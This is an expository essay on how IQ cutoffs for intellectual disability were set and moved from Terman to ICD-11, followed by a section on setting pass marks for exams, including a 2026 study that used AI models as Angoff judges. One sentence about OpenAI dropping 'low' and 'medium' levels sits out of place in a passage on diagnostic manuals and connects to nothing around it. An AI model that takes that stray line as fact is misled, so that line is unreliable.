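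Almost the same share of both large groups scored below fourteen, but the difference between them was larger at lower scores, as one would expect if a conductor's job required a mental age of about eleven or twelve. But 92 percent of the unemployed men scored eleven or above, so low intelligence could not explain why most of them had no work. To set a cutoff, Terman also needed to know what proportion of people who scored below eleven could do a conductor's job, or some other job, whereas the figures show what proportion of conductors scored below eleven. He called the evidence scanty and asked for tests of thousands of people in each of many occupations, to find the minimum intelligence each required. Wallin had asked for much the same thing.

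Terman never tested Wallin's farmers, but he thought they would have had mental ages of twelve to fourteen on a corrected scale. He reported that Binet's 1908 scale, which Wallin had also used, put the mental ages of American thirteen-year-olds about one and a half to two years too low. If he was right, the farmers' results had exposed a fault in the older scales, and the farmers would have scored above a limit of eleven on Terman's.

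### Fixing the share of people

The psychologists Rudolf Pintner and Donald Paterson proposed counting the lowest 3 percent of the population as feeble-minded and setting the score cutoff to match. James Miner, a psychologist who had tested young offenders for the juvenile court in Minneapolis, arrived at the same method independently. In *Deficiency and Delinquency* (1918), he presumed the lowest 0.5 percent of people to be intellectually deficient and treated the next 1 percent as doubtful.

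To apply the method, a psychologist tests a representative group of children of one age, ranks them, and finds the score below which the chosen share falls. The cutoff score may differ from one age to the next, but the share stays the same. With a fixed ratio IQ cutoff, the share can change with age. In the early results from Terman's scale, Miner found that a cutoff of 76 would have taken in 1 percent of the six-year-olds, 2 percent of the nine-year-olds and 7 percent of the thirteen-year-olds. He calculated that on a bell curve his own limits would lie 2.575 and 2.17 standard deviations below the average. Those limits would be about 61 and 67 on a modern deviation IQ scale.

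The same child could receive a different diagnosis under a different rule. *Point Scale Ratings of Ninety-Three Dependent Children*, a 1916 paper, classified 36 of the 93 children as feeble-minded under the old rule of a two- or three-year delay, and 14 under the 3 percent rule.

Someone still had to choose the percentage, and published estimates of how many people were feeble-minded ran from less than 0.2 percent to 5 percent. Miner noticed that the experts were often counting different groups. A state commission might count the people whom taxpayers would agree to support, a school might count the pupils who needed special classes, and a eugenist might count everyone he thought ideally should not have children. Miner set his 0.5 percent by asking how many people society could justify isolating indefinitely on the strength of a test, and his 1 percent by asking how many more would need lasting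 help. This tied the cutoff openly to its consequences. But the method is norm-referenced, so there will always be a lowest 0.5 percent, even if everyone in the population can look after themselves.

Terman objected that finding the lowest 2 percent of adults would require testing a representative sample, and many adults would refuse. He added that no single town could represent the country. San Francisco, for example, was full of labourers, while the business and professional classes lived across the bay in Oakland and Berkeley.

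Miner avoided part of this difficulty by using fifteen-year-olds, whom he took to be nearly mature. In seven Minneapolis school districts he tested every fifteen-year-old who had not finished the eighth grade, so he could find the lowest scorers without testing the highest. His limits were mental ages of ten for presumed deficiency and eleven for doubtful cases. Although Miner started from a share of the population rather than from individual lives, as Wallin had, both arrived at limits well below a mental age of twelve.

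However, Miner rejected Wallin's demand that the rule work both ways. He argued that tests detect a weak intellect but not a weak will, so a persistent offender in the doubtful zone should count as feeble-minded while a law-abiding person with the same score need not. Using a score as one piece of evidence among several is reasonable, but Miner's rule made a person's crimes proof of mental deficiency, and that deficiency could then justify confining them indefinitely.

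### The Army tests

During the First World War, the United States Army gave intelligence tests to about 1.75 million men. Army psychologists converted the scores into mental ages and put the average for white recruits at about thirteen. If a mental age of "twelve" included everyone under thirteen, more than 47 percent of white recruits would have counted as "morons", as would a larger share of Black recruits.

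Newspapers repeated this as a discovery about the country. *Is America Feeble-minded?* (English, 1922) complained that H. L. Mencken had announced it in Baltimore and that *The New York Times* had quoted an education official saying the same. Terman's figures make it much more likely that the limit, or the conversion into mental ages, was wrong. Only 30 percent of his unemployed men and 23 percent of his conductors had scored below thirteen, and it is hard to believe that the average recruit was less intelligent than a man who could not find work. The Army had used different tests, though, so the two sets of mental ages may not be equivalent.

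English, a psychologist, corrected two misunderstandings. The Army had given the name "inferior" to the lowest-scoring fifth of recruits, and some writers had taken the size of that group as cause for alarm. The same method would label a fifth of the French Academy inferior. English also explained that a mental age of thirteen did not mean that a man thought and behaved like a boy of thirteen, because whatever the tests measured probably stopped growing between fourteen and eighteen, while knowledge and judgment went on developing.

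The journalist Walter Lippmann attacked the figures in *The New Republic* the same month. Lothrop Stoddard, a popular writer on racial decline, had written that the average mental age of Americans was only about fourteen. Lippmann (1922), in *The Mental Age Of Americans*, called this as silly as saying that the average mile was three quarters of a mile long, arguing that the average adult cannot be less intelligent than the average adult.

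If test performance stops improving at fourteen, the average adult will do as well as the average fourteen-year-old, and this is no sign of deficiency. Lippmann's joke is a valid objection to measuring adults by a standard higher than the adult average, as Terman did when he assumed that the average adult had a mental age of sixteen. By that standard, an adult with a mental age of twelve has an IQ of 75. Dividing by thirteen, the Army's average, gives an IQ of 92, which is close to the middle of the population.

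A week later, Lippmann (1922), in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, warned that numbers made an intelligence test look like a ruler or a pair of scales. People can separate length from an object's other properties, whether they are measuring soldiers or bricks, but he did not think psychologists could do the same with intelligence. *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, a 1923 essay by the psychologist Edwin Boring, mentions competent Army surgeons who, like Wallin's farmers, scored low. Boring thought people were wrong to take the score as a description of the whole mind, but he did not conclude that the tests were worthless.

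### What a diagnosis could lead to

The case histories that Kohs had used against Wallin show how much the label affected people's lives. "Mamie C.", aged 24, had lived at Vineland for 17 years and had a mental age of 10. Goddard described her as truthful, trustworthy, very efficient and needing very little supervision, yet he argued for keeping people like her in institutions for life so that they would have no children. "David F.", aged 19, had a mental age of 11.5 and could have earned his living by repairing shoes. He ran away from the institution in Illinois, failed to make a life outside and ended up back there. Huey wanted him kept under permanent control and somehow prevented from becoming a father.

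Test scores could also keep people out of the country. When Goddard's tests of one group of immigrants suggested that half were feeble-minded, he warned that it was never wise to discard a scientific result "because of apparent absurdity". Deportations for feeble-mindedness doubled the following year, according to NPR's *It Took a Eugenicist to Come Up With Moron* (2014). Wallin had treated similarly absurd results as evidence that the limit was wrong.

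In 1924 Virginia authorities committed seventeen-year-old Carrie Buck to the State Colony for Epileptics and Feeble-Minded, where her mother Emma already lived. Carrie had become pregnant, and later said that a nephew of her foster parents had raped her. Testers gave her a mental age of nine, which made her a "moron" under the 1910 classification. Emma's mental age was seven years and eleven months, at the line between "imbecile" and "moron".

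Virginia had just passed a law that allowed its institutions to sterilise residents, and the colony chose Carrie to test it in court. At the trial, a social worker said that Carrie's baby, Vivian, then under eight months old, did not look quite normal. The Supreme Court upheld the law by eight votes to one in *Buck v. Bell* (1927). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough", ignoring the distinction between the classes. The colony sterilised Carrie that October and released her soon after. She married and worked for a living, and Vivian made the honour roll at school before dying of an illness at eight.

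Carrie Buck had a mental age of nine, so even the lower cutoff that Wallin had reached by 1920 would not have protected her. But Wallin considered a person at that level feeble-minded only if they could not support themselves and keep the law, and that condition might have protected her.

### Goddard and Doll

Goddard once insisted that people of low intelligence were far more numerous than anyone supposed (reproduced in New Learning Online's *Goddard on IQ*). In 1928 he reversed himself, writing, "I fear I have gone over to the enemy" (quoted by NPR). He accepted that only a small proportion of people with a mental age of twelve were feeble-minded, meaning unable to manage their own affairs. He also wrote that the "moron" was not incurable and did not generally need to live in an institution.

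Edgar Doll, who had worked under Goddard and later directed the Vineland laboratory, developed a scale that addressed the objection. The Vineland Social Maturity Scale, which he published in 1935, scored what people did in daily life, such as dressing themselves, handling money and going about town alone. The examiner usually questioned someone who knew the person well. Doll kept the arithmetic of the old tests, so the answers gave a "social age", and dividing that by actual age gave a "social quotient".

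In 1941, Doll's *The Essentials of an Inclusive Concept of Mental Deficiency* listed six criteria, all of which a person had to meet. The first was social incompetence, which had to result from low intelligence. The low intelligence had to come from arrested development, last into adulthood, have a constitutional origin and be essentially incurable. A low score could therefore support a diagnosis but was no longer enough for one. Wallin's farmers would not have met the first criterion, whatever their mental ages. Later definitions that rely on adaptive behaviour follow Doll in requiring more than a low score.

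The last criterion in Doll's definition was that the condition be incurable, a belief Goddard had given up. This criterion was harder to apply because it depended on the person's future. By Doll's criteria, a young woman who failed to cope at seventeen and supported herself at thirty had never been mentally deficient, but nobody examining her at seventeen could have known that.

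## 1959 to 2022: the bands are moved, renamed and partly dropped

### An upper limit of 85

In 1959 the American association, by then called the American Association on Mental Deficiency, published a manual by the psychologist Rick Heber that changed both the names and the rule. Heber called the condition "mental retardation", a term the association has since dropped too. He defined it as below-average general intelligence that begins in childhood and goes along with impaired adaptive behaviour. Smith, in *Social Constructions of Mental Retardation*, traces most of this to Doll's 1941 definition. But Heber left out Doll's last two requirements, that the disability be constitutional in origin and incurable. Under his definition, a person who learned to cope would no longer have the condition.

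Heber also dropped the words "idiot", "imbecile" and "moron" and graded IQ in steps of roughly one standard deviation. *Mental Retardation* (Reschly, Myers and Hartel, 2002) lists his five levels as "borderline" (67 to 85), "mild" (50 to 66), "moderate" (33 to 49), "severe" (16 to 32) and "profound" (below 16).

The top level reached 85, 15 points above Terman's limit of 70. *Classification in Mental Retardation* (Grossman, 1983), a later manual of the association, explained that Heber's group knew many people with scores between 70 and 85 managed well enough, but did not worry much about them because a diagnosis also required impaired adaptive behaviour.

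This reasoning required a sound measure of adaptive behaviour, and none existed in 1959. The association recommended Doll's Vineland scale and left clinicians to interpret the result. Heber wrote in 1961 that if an adequate test became available, he could presumably set a limit for behaviour, also at one standard deviation. In 1972 a critic named Clausen objected that testers were still diagnosing people from their IQs and that the adaptive behaviour requirement made no practical difference. If he was right, almost one American in six could be diagnosed under the IQ limit of 85.

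Other critics did not want the term to cover such small differences. One speaker, in a speech that the Disability History Museum reproduces, quotes the official definition but adds two adjectives to require "significant" sub-average intelligence and "distinct" impairment. The speaker describes a major international controversy over whether to extend the concept to people only slightly below the norm.

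### What moving the line does

The disagreement affected many people, because the number of people at each score rises steeply between 70 and 85. The shares below come from the National Academies' *The Relationship of Intelligence and Adaptive Behavior*, a chapter of the volume edited by Reschly and colleagues. They assume an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

| Cutoff | Share scoring below it | Share scoring at or below it |
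|---|---|---|
| 85 | 15.87% | 17.62% |
| 80 | 9.18% | 10.20% |
| 75 | 4.75% | 5.48% |
| 70 | 2.28% | 2.68% |

The two columns differ because tests report whole numbers, so "70 and below" includes everyone up to 71 on the underlying curve. Changing "below 70" to "70 or below" adds about a sixth to the number of people included. Raising the limit from "70 or below" to "75 or below" slightly more than doubles it.

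These are the shares who meet the IQ requirement, and fewer people receive the diagnosis. Surveys usually find that 1 to 1.5 percent of the population have it, and none has come close to 5 percent. The behaviour requirement removes fewer people the more closely behaviour scores follow IQ. If the two matched perfectly, it would remove nobody. If they were unrelated, and a person had to be two standard deviations below average on both, only 2.28 percent of 2.28 percent would qualify, or about one person in 1,900.

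Published correlations between IQ and scores on behaviour scales run from nearly zero to nearly one, depending largely on what the scale asks about. The Adaptive Behavior Inventory for Children left out practical thinking, such as reading or handling money, and its scores barely correlated with IQ. Almost no child with an IQ between 55 and 75 scored low enough on it to count as impaired, so schools that relied on it would have classed almost no pupils as mildly disabled. Scales that include practical thinking correlate more strongly with IQ, at about 0.4 or 0.5 for those parts. A clinic could therefore change the number of diagnoses as much by choosing a different behaviour scale as by moving the IQ limit.

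### Back to 70

In 1973 the association dropped the "borderline" level and lowered the IQ limit to two standard deviations below average, or about 70. Grossman, who edited the new manual, recalled that users of the old one had been uneasy about a definition that could cover so much of the population. Reschly and colleagues add that the association was responding in part to evidence that schools were labelling too many minority pupils.

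Burton Blatt, dean of education at Syracuse University, said that the new definition had "cured" millions of people, according to a history by the State of Minnesota. About 29 million Americans had IQs between the old and new limits, though most of them had never been diagnosed. In *On the Language of Mental Retardation*, Blatt wrote that experts could redefine the condition "anytime we get an official quorum to agree". He still considered the condition real, in the way that other human inventions are real. A drawback of the change was that fewer children qualified for special schooling. In 1975, Congress adopted the 1973 definition in the law that guaranteed disabled children an education.

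Lowering the cutoff from 85 to 70 protected many minority pupils from the label, but it could not equalize the rates at which groups were labelled. If poverty, or taking the test in a second language, lowers a group's average to 90, about 37 percent of that group would score below 85, a little over twice the 16 percent in a group that averages 100. About 9 percent would score below 70, four times the 2.3 percent in the other group. A lower cutoff therefore mislabels fewer children but increases the disproportion, which only a better test or a real check on behaviour can remove.

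The association's next change came in 1983, when Grossman set the cutoff at "IQ 70 or below". The previous cutoff, two standard deviations below the mean, was an IQ of 67 or less on the Stanford–Binet and 69 or less on the Wechsler scales, the other leading tests. Grossman replaced these figures because they implied an accuracy that nobody had intended and because many users ignored the difference between the tests. If clinicians apply the new figure literally, the share of people who qualify rises from 2.3 to 2.7 percent on the Wechsler scales and to about 3.5 percent on the Stanford–Binet, although Grossman thought the number would stay the same.

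Grossman treated 70 as the middle of a zone, not a strict cutoff, because a person who scored 70 would score between about 66 and 74 on two retests out of three. The Supreme Court later relied on this point in *Hall v. Florida* (2014). Clinicians could diagnose people who scored up to 75, particularly in schools. Grossman gave the example of an eight-year-old with an IQ of 73 who was failing at school and not coping in daily life. The diagnosis would depend on whether the other evidence pointed to poor reasoning and judgment or to some other cause. Official policy now also met Wallin's demand that the rule work both ways, since clinicians could decide that someone who scored below 70 did not have the condition. Terman had never done this in his examples.

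Grossman described the limit of 70 as a "professional consensus" that the committee had reached by weighing the consequences of the alternatives, and he did not claim that human intelligence has a natural break there. A limit of 75 would give more people access to special classes and job training but would bring in some who did not belong there. A limit of 65 would reduce those mistakes but deny help to many who needed it. This is a respectable way to choose a cutoff, similar to Miner's in 1918, but it requires knowing how much help people need at each score. Grossman wrote, without giving figures, that most people below 70 needed special services and that the need above 70 was rarer and less pressing. He also admitted that nobody knew how much measured intelligence a person needs to get along in society, the question Wallin had wanted psychologists to answer in 1916.

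### Terman's boundaries under new names

The diagnosis now required two kinds of evidence, but IQ still determined the level of severity. In Grossman's manual, "profound" meant an IQ below 20 or 25, "severe" went up to between 35 and 40, "moderate" to between 50 and 55, and "mild" to about 70. Terman's boundaries of 1916 had been "20 or 25", 50 and 70. After changing the names and temporarily raising the upper limit to 85, the association had returned almost exactly to his bands, with the old "imbecile" class split in two.

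Grossman made the boundaries overlap on purpose. A clinician could call someone with an IQ of 53 either mildly or moderately disabled, depending on other tests and what else was known about the person. The overlap dealt with false precision at the boundaries but left IQ as the main measure of severity.

The boundary between mild and moderate disability had a stronger basis than the others because it roughly separated two overlapping groups that Grossman described. About a quarter of people with the diagnosis had brain damage or an identifiable condition such as Down syndrome. They usually had IQs in the moderate range or lower, and often received a diagnosis in infancy. The rest showed no physical signs, were mostly poor and mildly disabled, and often went unnoticed until they started school. Many of them lived independently as adults.

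Reschly and colleagues cite a federal survey that is consistent with this. Among children aged three to ten in Atlanta, it found that 8.7 in every 1,000 had the diagnosis, and about a third of those were more than mildly disabled. That is nearly 3 in 1,000, whereas the bell curve alone would put only 1.3 in 1,000 below an IQ of 55. Injuries and genetic conditions evidently add people at the bottom whom the curve does not predict. So the line between mild and moderate disability roughly follows a difference in causes, even if the two groups overlap. The limit of 70, on which a person's whole diagnosis could depend, does not follow any such difference.

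### Support instead of severity

The association, by then called the American Association on Mental Retardation, removed the severity levels altogether in its 1992 manual. The manual described the condition as a result of how a person's abilities meet the demands of their surroundings, and no longer as a trait of the person. Terman's diagnosis of "socially feeble" had also depended on where a person lived, but he had kept it separate from the score.

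Clinicians were to record how much support a person needed instead of assigning one of the four levels. Support could be intermittent (occasional), limited (steady but not intense), extensive (long-term and serious) or pervasive (constant and intense throughout life). The practical argument for this is strong, because a social worker cannot tell from an IQ of 60 whether someone needs help with cooking, with money or with nothing. The upper IQ limit for a diagnosis became "approximately 70 to 75", and a person also had to have limitations in at least two of ten areas, including communication, self-care and work.

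Many psychologists disliked the result. John Jacobson, a former president of the association's own psychology division, called the manual "a political manifesto, not a clinical document". MacMillan and colleagues (1995), in *Heightened Concerns Over the 1992 AAMR Definition*, argued that the association had put ideology before precision and made the diagnosis depend on kinds of behaviour that nobody could yet measure reliably. They were particularly concerned about research, because if two studies describe their participants as needing "limited" support, a reader cannot tell whether the participants are alike. The support people need depends partly on where they live.

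Gresham and colleagues (1995), in *Critical Analysis of the 1992 AAMR Definition*, warned that a limit of 75 could bring back the overrepresentation of minority pupils that the 1973 manual had tried to reduce. The table of shares supports their worry, since a limit of 75 would give clinicians twice as many candidates as a limit of 70. Grossman had already allowed 75 in 1983, and Smith reports that the 1977 manual permitted a diagnosis up to ten points above 70 if adaptive behaviour was markedly impaired. But clinicians had needed a reason to go above 70 until the new wording put 75 in the ordinary range.

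The critics had a better case on measurement. The National Academies found no explanation of why the association had chosen ten skill areas, or why those ten. Thompson, who ran computer simulations for the National Academies' committee, found that more people qualify when they need deficits in two of ten areas than in two of four, because they have more chances to fall short. The two-of-ten requirement was itself a cutoff, though a less visible one than those the association had removed from another part of the definition.

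Greenspan thought the new approach reflected better ways of treating people, but he conceded that it had no research behind it. He added that a radical new scheme would win full acceptance only if its promoters could create at least "the illusion" that science was driving the field.

Other professional bodies did not follow. In 1994 the American Psychiatric Association kept the four IQ levels and the limit of 70 in the fourth edition of its *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM-IV), but borrowed the idea of listing skill areas. In 1996 a division of the American Psychological Association set exact limits for both IQ and adaptive behaviour, at two standard deviations below average.

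### When test norms grow old

A cutoff can also move without anyone deciding to move it. Performance on IQ tests has risen by about three points a decade, a trend called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. A child who takes a test twenty years after its publication is compared with the children of twenty years earlier, who did worse on it. The child's IQ therefore comes out about six points higher than it would against current norms, and fewer children fall below 70. When the publisher issues a new test with fresh norms, scores drop again.

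Psychologists could observe this in American schools, which must re-examine pupils in special education at least every three years. In 1991 a new version of the Wechsler test for children replaced one whose norms were 19 years old, so many pupils took the old version first and the new one later. In a study published in 2003, Tomoe Kanaya, Matthew Scullin and Stephen Ceci used records from nine sites around the country to compare pupils who had changed to the newer test with pupils who had taken the same version twice. They needed the second group because children selected for low scores tend to score a little higher next time by chance, and practice may also raise their scores.

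Pupils in the borderline and mild ranges lost an average of 5.6 points when they changed tests, and were more likely to receive the diagnosis than pupils who had repeated the same version. The encyclopedia entry *Flynn Effect* also puts the drop at more than five points. At three points a decade, the Flynn effect predicts a loss of 5.7 points over nineteen years, which almost exactly matches the result. The researchers did not assign the tests at random, but schools presumably changed versions because a new one had come out, not because particular pupils were getting worse.

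A drop of that size is harmless for a pupil who scores 105, but a pupil who scores 73 on the old test would score 67 on the new one, below the cutoff of 70. If everyone's performance had risen equally, only about 0.9 percent of children would have scored below 70 on the old test by 1991, and the new test would have restored the share to 2.3 percent. Science News' *IQ Yo-Yo* reports that diagnoses in schools fell to their lowest near the end of a test's use and rose sharply when a harder test replaced it. Some children therefore lost help or gained a diagnosis because of the age of their school's test.

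Updating a test's norms corrects a child's rank, but as performance rises, a child must also solve more tasks to get the same score. At three points a decade, scores rise 15 points in fifty years, so a person who scores 70 against the norms of 2000 would have scored about 85 against those of 1950. Someone at today's limit of about 70 therefore solves about as many tasks as someone once did at the limit of 85, which the association abandoned as far too high. Daily life may have become more demanding since then, and the gains may not reflect the abilities people need to cope. Either way, a fixed rank does not correspond to a fixed ability to manage one's affairs.

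### What survived

In 2002 the association set a numerical limit for behaviour. A person had to be at least two standard deviations below average in conceptual, social or practical skills, or on an overall score for all three (Sass, 2015, *Definitions of Intellectual Disability/Mental Retardation*). The association had just renamed itself the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities when, in 2008, it changed the name of the condition to "intellectual disability". Robert Schalock, one of the main writers of its manuals, explained in AAIDD's *Intellectual Disability* that the old term was pejorative and that the definition was otherwise the same. The 2021 manual kept the limit of about two standard deviations and raised the age by which the disability must appear from 18 to 22, the age that federal law on developmental disabilities already used.

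American psychiatrists stopped using IQ scores to set the level of intellectual disability in 2013. DSM-5, the fifth edition of their manual, kept the mild, moderate, severe and profound levels, but clinicians now choose the level by how well a person manages conceptual, social and practical demands, as the Johns Hopkins Guides' *Intellectual Disability (Intellectual Developmental Disorder)* explains. A woman with an IQ of 48 who holds a job and travels alone can now count as mildly disabled, though her score would have put her at the moderate level under DSM-IV. DSM-IV would have rated a man with an IQ of 62 as mildly disabled, but he can now count as moderately disabled if he needs daily help.

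Both American manuals stopped using IQ scores to grade severity, having earlier stopped treating them as sufficient for a diagnosis. But both kept an approximate upper IQ limit because, while a clinician can describe the help a person needs, schools, courts and benefit offices have to decide whether that person qualifies. OpenAI dropped its "low" and "medium" levels for a similar reason.

Some officials kept using exact numbers. According to Reschly and colleagues, in 2002 the US Social Security Administration accepted an IQ of 59 or less as proof that an adult with the diagnosis could not work. Someone who scored 60 to 70 had to prove a further impairment. The states' IQ limits for special education ranged from about 69 to 80, so a child could lose the diagnosis by moving to another state. But an earlier comparison found that states with stricter limits did not always have fewer pupils with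 the diagnosis, which suggests that local practice often mattered more than the official limit.

The World Health Organization (WHO) made a smaller change than the Americans did when it revised its *International Classification of Diseases*. Its member states approved the eleventh edition, ICD-11, in May 2019 and began reporting health statistics under it in January 2022, according to the record of the WHO's *Clinical descriptions and diagnostic requirements for ICD-11 mental, behavioural and neurodevelopmental disorders* (2024). ICD-11 still defines the milder grades by standard deviations, but applies them to adaptive behaviour as well as intelligence. A mild disorder is about two to three standard deviations below average (Find-A-Code, *6A00.0 Disorder of intellectual development, mild*), and a moderate one is about three to four below (CISMeF, *Disorder of intellectual development, moderate*).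 On an IQ scale these boundaries fall at 70, 55 and 40, so the line between mild and moderate is five points higher than Terman's.

Severe and profound disorders have the same numerical definition, four or more standard deviations below average. Clinicians tell them apart only by adaptive behaviour, because IQ tests cannot reliably rank people that far below average, as Find-A-Code's *6A00.3 Disorder of intellectual development, profound* explains. In a normal distribution, about one person in 30,000 has an IQ below 40, so a sample of 2,000 people used to set a test's norms will probably include nobody in that range for comparison.

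Many countries have no suitable tests for people at any level. For these countries, ICD-11 provides behavioural indicators, which describe what people with each grade of disability can typically do at different ages. *An international field study of the ICD-11 behavioural indicators* (Lemay and colleagues, 2022) tested them with clinicians in several countries. *Reliability and Validity of the Diagnostic Instrument on Adaptive Behaviour* (2025) reports on a new scale that Dutch researchers developed for people with the most severe disabilities, because scales of daily skills, like intelligence tests, may fail to distinguish between them.

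## 1971 onwards: are cutoffs on tests always arbitrary?

Like the schools and courts that kept an IQ limit, examiners who license doctors and lawyers have to decide yes or no on each applicant. Testing specialists have developed formal procedures for choosing a pass mark, known as standard setting. They have argued for almost fifty years about whether these procedures make a cutoff any less arbitrary.

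### The Angoff method

The most common procedure for setting test cutoffs in medical education is named after William Angoff, a researcher at the Educational Testing Service in the United States, who described it in 1971. Chapman (2014), in *Angovian Methods for Standard Setting in Medical Education*, found no more than nine sentences about it in Angoff's 93-page chapter. The version most examiners now use appears only in a footnote.

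The judges, who should know the subject and the candidates well, first picture a "minimally acceptable person", someone just good enough to pass. For each question, every judge estimates the probability that this person would answer correctly. The sum of a judge's estimates is the score that judge expects the person to get, and the pass mark is the average of these sums across judges. In many later versions, the judges also look at how real candidates performed, discuss their estimates and revise them.

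Suppose three judges set the pass mark for a test of five questions. The last column shows what happens if Judge C is much stricter.

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Judge C, if strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Sum | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.4 |

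With the ordinary Judge C, the sums average (3.0 + 2.8 + 3.2) ÷ 3 = 3.0, so a candidate passes with three correct answers. With the strict Judge C, the average is (3.0 + 2.8 + 4.4) ÷ 3 = 3.4. Scores are whole numbers, so candidates now need four correct answers, and everyone who got exactly three fails because of one judge. In a panel of ten, the same change in one judge's sum would move the average by 0.12 instead of 0.4. Using the median would remove the effect here, because the middle sum is 3.0 in both cases.

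Judges can differ this much partly because they picture different people. Angoff wrote both of what a barely acceptable person "could" answer and of what that person "would" answer, and when a colleague later asked which he meant, he said it did not matter very much. Chapman sees a deeper problem. Medical schools want a criterion-referenced pass mark, one based on what a doctor must know, but the judges end up predicting how a group of weak students will perform. If weak students often get a question about a dangerous drug dose wrong, judges who predict this accurately will give the question a low estimate and so lower the pass mark, even though every doctor should know the dose. Chapman would rather ask whether each question covers something that any passing student must know.

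### Glass's objection

Gene Glass, an education researcher at the University of Colorado, doubted that any procedure could help. In his monograph *Standards and Criteria* (1976), he examined six ways of setting a pass mark and concluded that each was either openly arbitrary or relied on an arbitrary premise. He published it as a journal article in 1978, when American states were starting to require minimum competence tests for high school graduation.

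Some pass marks were norm-referenced, meaning they were based on how other people scored. California, for example, let pupils over sixteen leave high school early if they matched the median score of graduating seniors. Other examiners started from 100 percent and subtracted points for careless mistakes, but they had no reason to subtract 5 points rather than 20.

Other methods calculated which cutoff would do the least harm. Suppose a cutoff of 60 wrongly fails 5 candidates and wrongly passes 20, while a cutoff of 70 wrongly fails 15 and wrongly passes 8. If both mistakes are equally bad, 70 is better, with 23 mistakes against 25. If wrongly failing someone is twice as bad, those mistakes count double and 60 is better, with a total of 30 against 38. Glass objected that somebody still had to decide how bad each mistake was, and that people would decide differently. This is true, but it's easier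 to argue about the consequences of a mistake than about a bare number. Miner and Grossman had both defended their IQ limits by weighing such consequences.

Glass found the same difficulty in a 1972 experiment in which a researcher named Block taught matrix algebra to 91 eighth-graders. Block trained different groups until they could answer 65, 75, 85 or 95 percent of the questions correctly. The 95 percent group did best on a later test, but the 85 percent group liked algebra most. To pick one level as the standard, Block would have had to decide how much liking algebra was worth. Glass accepted that a cutoff would be persuasive if pupils gained nothing further beyond a certain score, but he expected such cases to be rare.

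Glass was most critical of the idea of minimal competence, on which Angoff's method depends. He argued that for any minimum reading level for parents, one could find successful parents who read less well. Wallin had used his Iowan farmers to make the same kind of argument against a cutoff at a mental age of twelve. Glass compared minimal competence to the "minimal lethal dose", which toxicologists had given up because no dose kills every animal while a slightly smaller one kills none. But toxicologists still recommend limits on exposure to poisons. When harm increases gradually, there is no natural boundary, but there can still be good reasons to set a limit in one range rather than another.

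Glass's best evidence came from a 1976 study by Andrews and Hecht, in which eight judges used two methods to set a pass mark for the same 180-question professional examination. In Ebel's method, judges sort questions by difficulty and relevance, then decide what share of each kind a barely qualified candidate should get right. This gave a pass mark of 69 percent. In Nedelsky's method, judges cross out the wrong answers that a barely qualified candidate would recognise as wrong, then assume the candidate guesses among the remaining answers. This gave a pass mark of 46 percent.

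Glass estimated that 7 percent of candidates would pass by Ebel's method and 63 percent by Nedelsky's. He based these estimates on an assumption that the average candidate answered half the questions correctly, not on observed pass rates. If the average were 75 percent, with the same spread, the pass rates would be about 68 and 99 percent, which is still a large gap. Part of the gap may come from Nedelsky's arithmetic. His method assumes that a barely competent candidate rules out any options they recognize as wrong and guesses among the rest. On a question with four options, their chance of answering correctly can therefore only be 25, 33, 50 or 100 percent, so a judge can't record that they would probably know the answer.

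### Arbitrary or capricious

James Popham, a specialist in educational testing, replied in the same journal issue that a pass mark could depend on judgement without being capricious. A judge who sentences a burglar to four years cannot prove that three years and eleven months would be wrong, but the sentence is not random if the judge has heard the evidence and compared similar cases. American courts make the same distinction in the licensing cases that The Bar Examiner (2002) discusses. They call unreasonable decisions "arbitrary", but do not object to judgement in choosing among legitimate options.

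Popham was right that "arbitrary" has two meanings, and most specialists have accepted the distinction. It is a defense of setting cutoffs in general, but examiners still have to show that a particular panel was not capricious. If the same eight people can set the cutoff at 69 percent using one method and 46 percent using another, careful deliberation alone doesn't justify the result.

In *Cut scores and democracy*, Dorn interprets Popham and the philosopher Michael Scriven, another critic of Glass, as making a more practical argument, that arbitrary cutoffs are justified if they improve education. Scriven had also told Glass that having no standards would lead to worse injustice than having arbitrary ones. Glass answered that "nothing may be safer and better than an arbitrary something", and gave the example of a Florida school district that had classed pupils with IQs below 75 as mentally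 retarded.

About 10 percent of the district's pupils had received the label. In 1975 administrators replaced the limit with the American association's new definition, which required several indicators together. That September, so many pupils lost the label that regular classrooms filled with children whom the teachers had no training or materials to teach. After a chaotic month, the district went back to its old limit.

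Glass thought the administrators should have reduced the share from 10 percent to 7 or 8 and watched how the schools coped. More generally, he wanted educators to judge whether performance was rising or falling, because they could agree on that more easily than on what level was good enough. His advice suits a district that can change its policy gradually, but it is less useful to a licensing board, which must decide whether each candidate may treat patients.

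### How much panels disagree now

At a medical school in Dubai, ten trained judges used the Angoff method on a 120-question examination. *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* (Kassab and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most lenient judge's estimates averaged 59 percent and the strictest judge's averaged 81 percent. The 73 students scored 75 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 15. If their scores followed a bell curve, about 85 percent of them would pass by the most lenient judge's standard and only about a third by the strictest judge's.

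Averaging reduced the problem considerably. The panel's cutoff was 69.1 percent, and differences among judges gave it a typical error of 2.3 points. By the same bell-curve estimate, a shift of that size would change the result for about four students. The school then subtracted 4.5 points to allow for measurement error in the students' scores, and 52 students passed. A larger panel would shrink the remaining error, but it would not correct a mistake that all the judges shared.

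The researchers also tried a norm-referenced method based on the best students' scores. They report a cutoff of 68.2 percent and only 47 passes, but their comparison of the two methods looks wrong. They say they subtracted the same allowance from both cutoffs, yet by their formula the norm-referenced cutoff could not exceed 65.5 percent after the subtraction. If 68.2 percent was the cutoff before the subtraction, the two methods differed by only about one point.

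Five AI models also acted as judges and together set a cutoff of 68.9 percent, which passed and failed the same students. The models agreed with one another more closely than the teachers did, but Kassab and colleagues warn that this may reflect similar training rather than better judgement. The researchers had also given the models and teachers the same records of the students' past grades, which may have made their estimates more similar.

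### What makes a cutoff defensible

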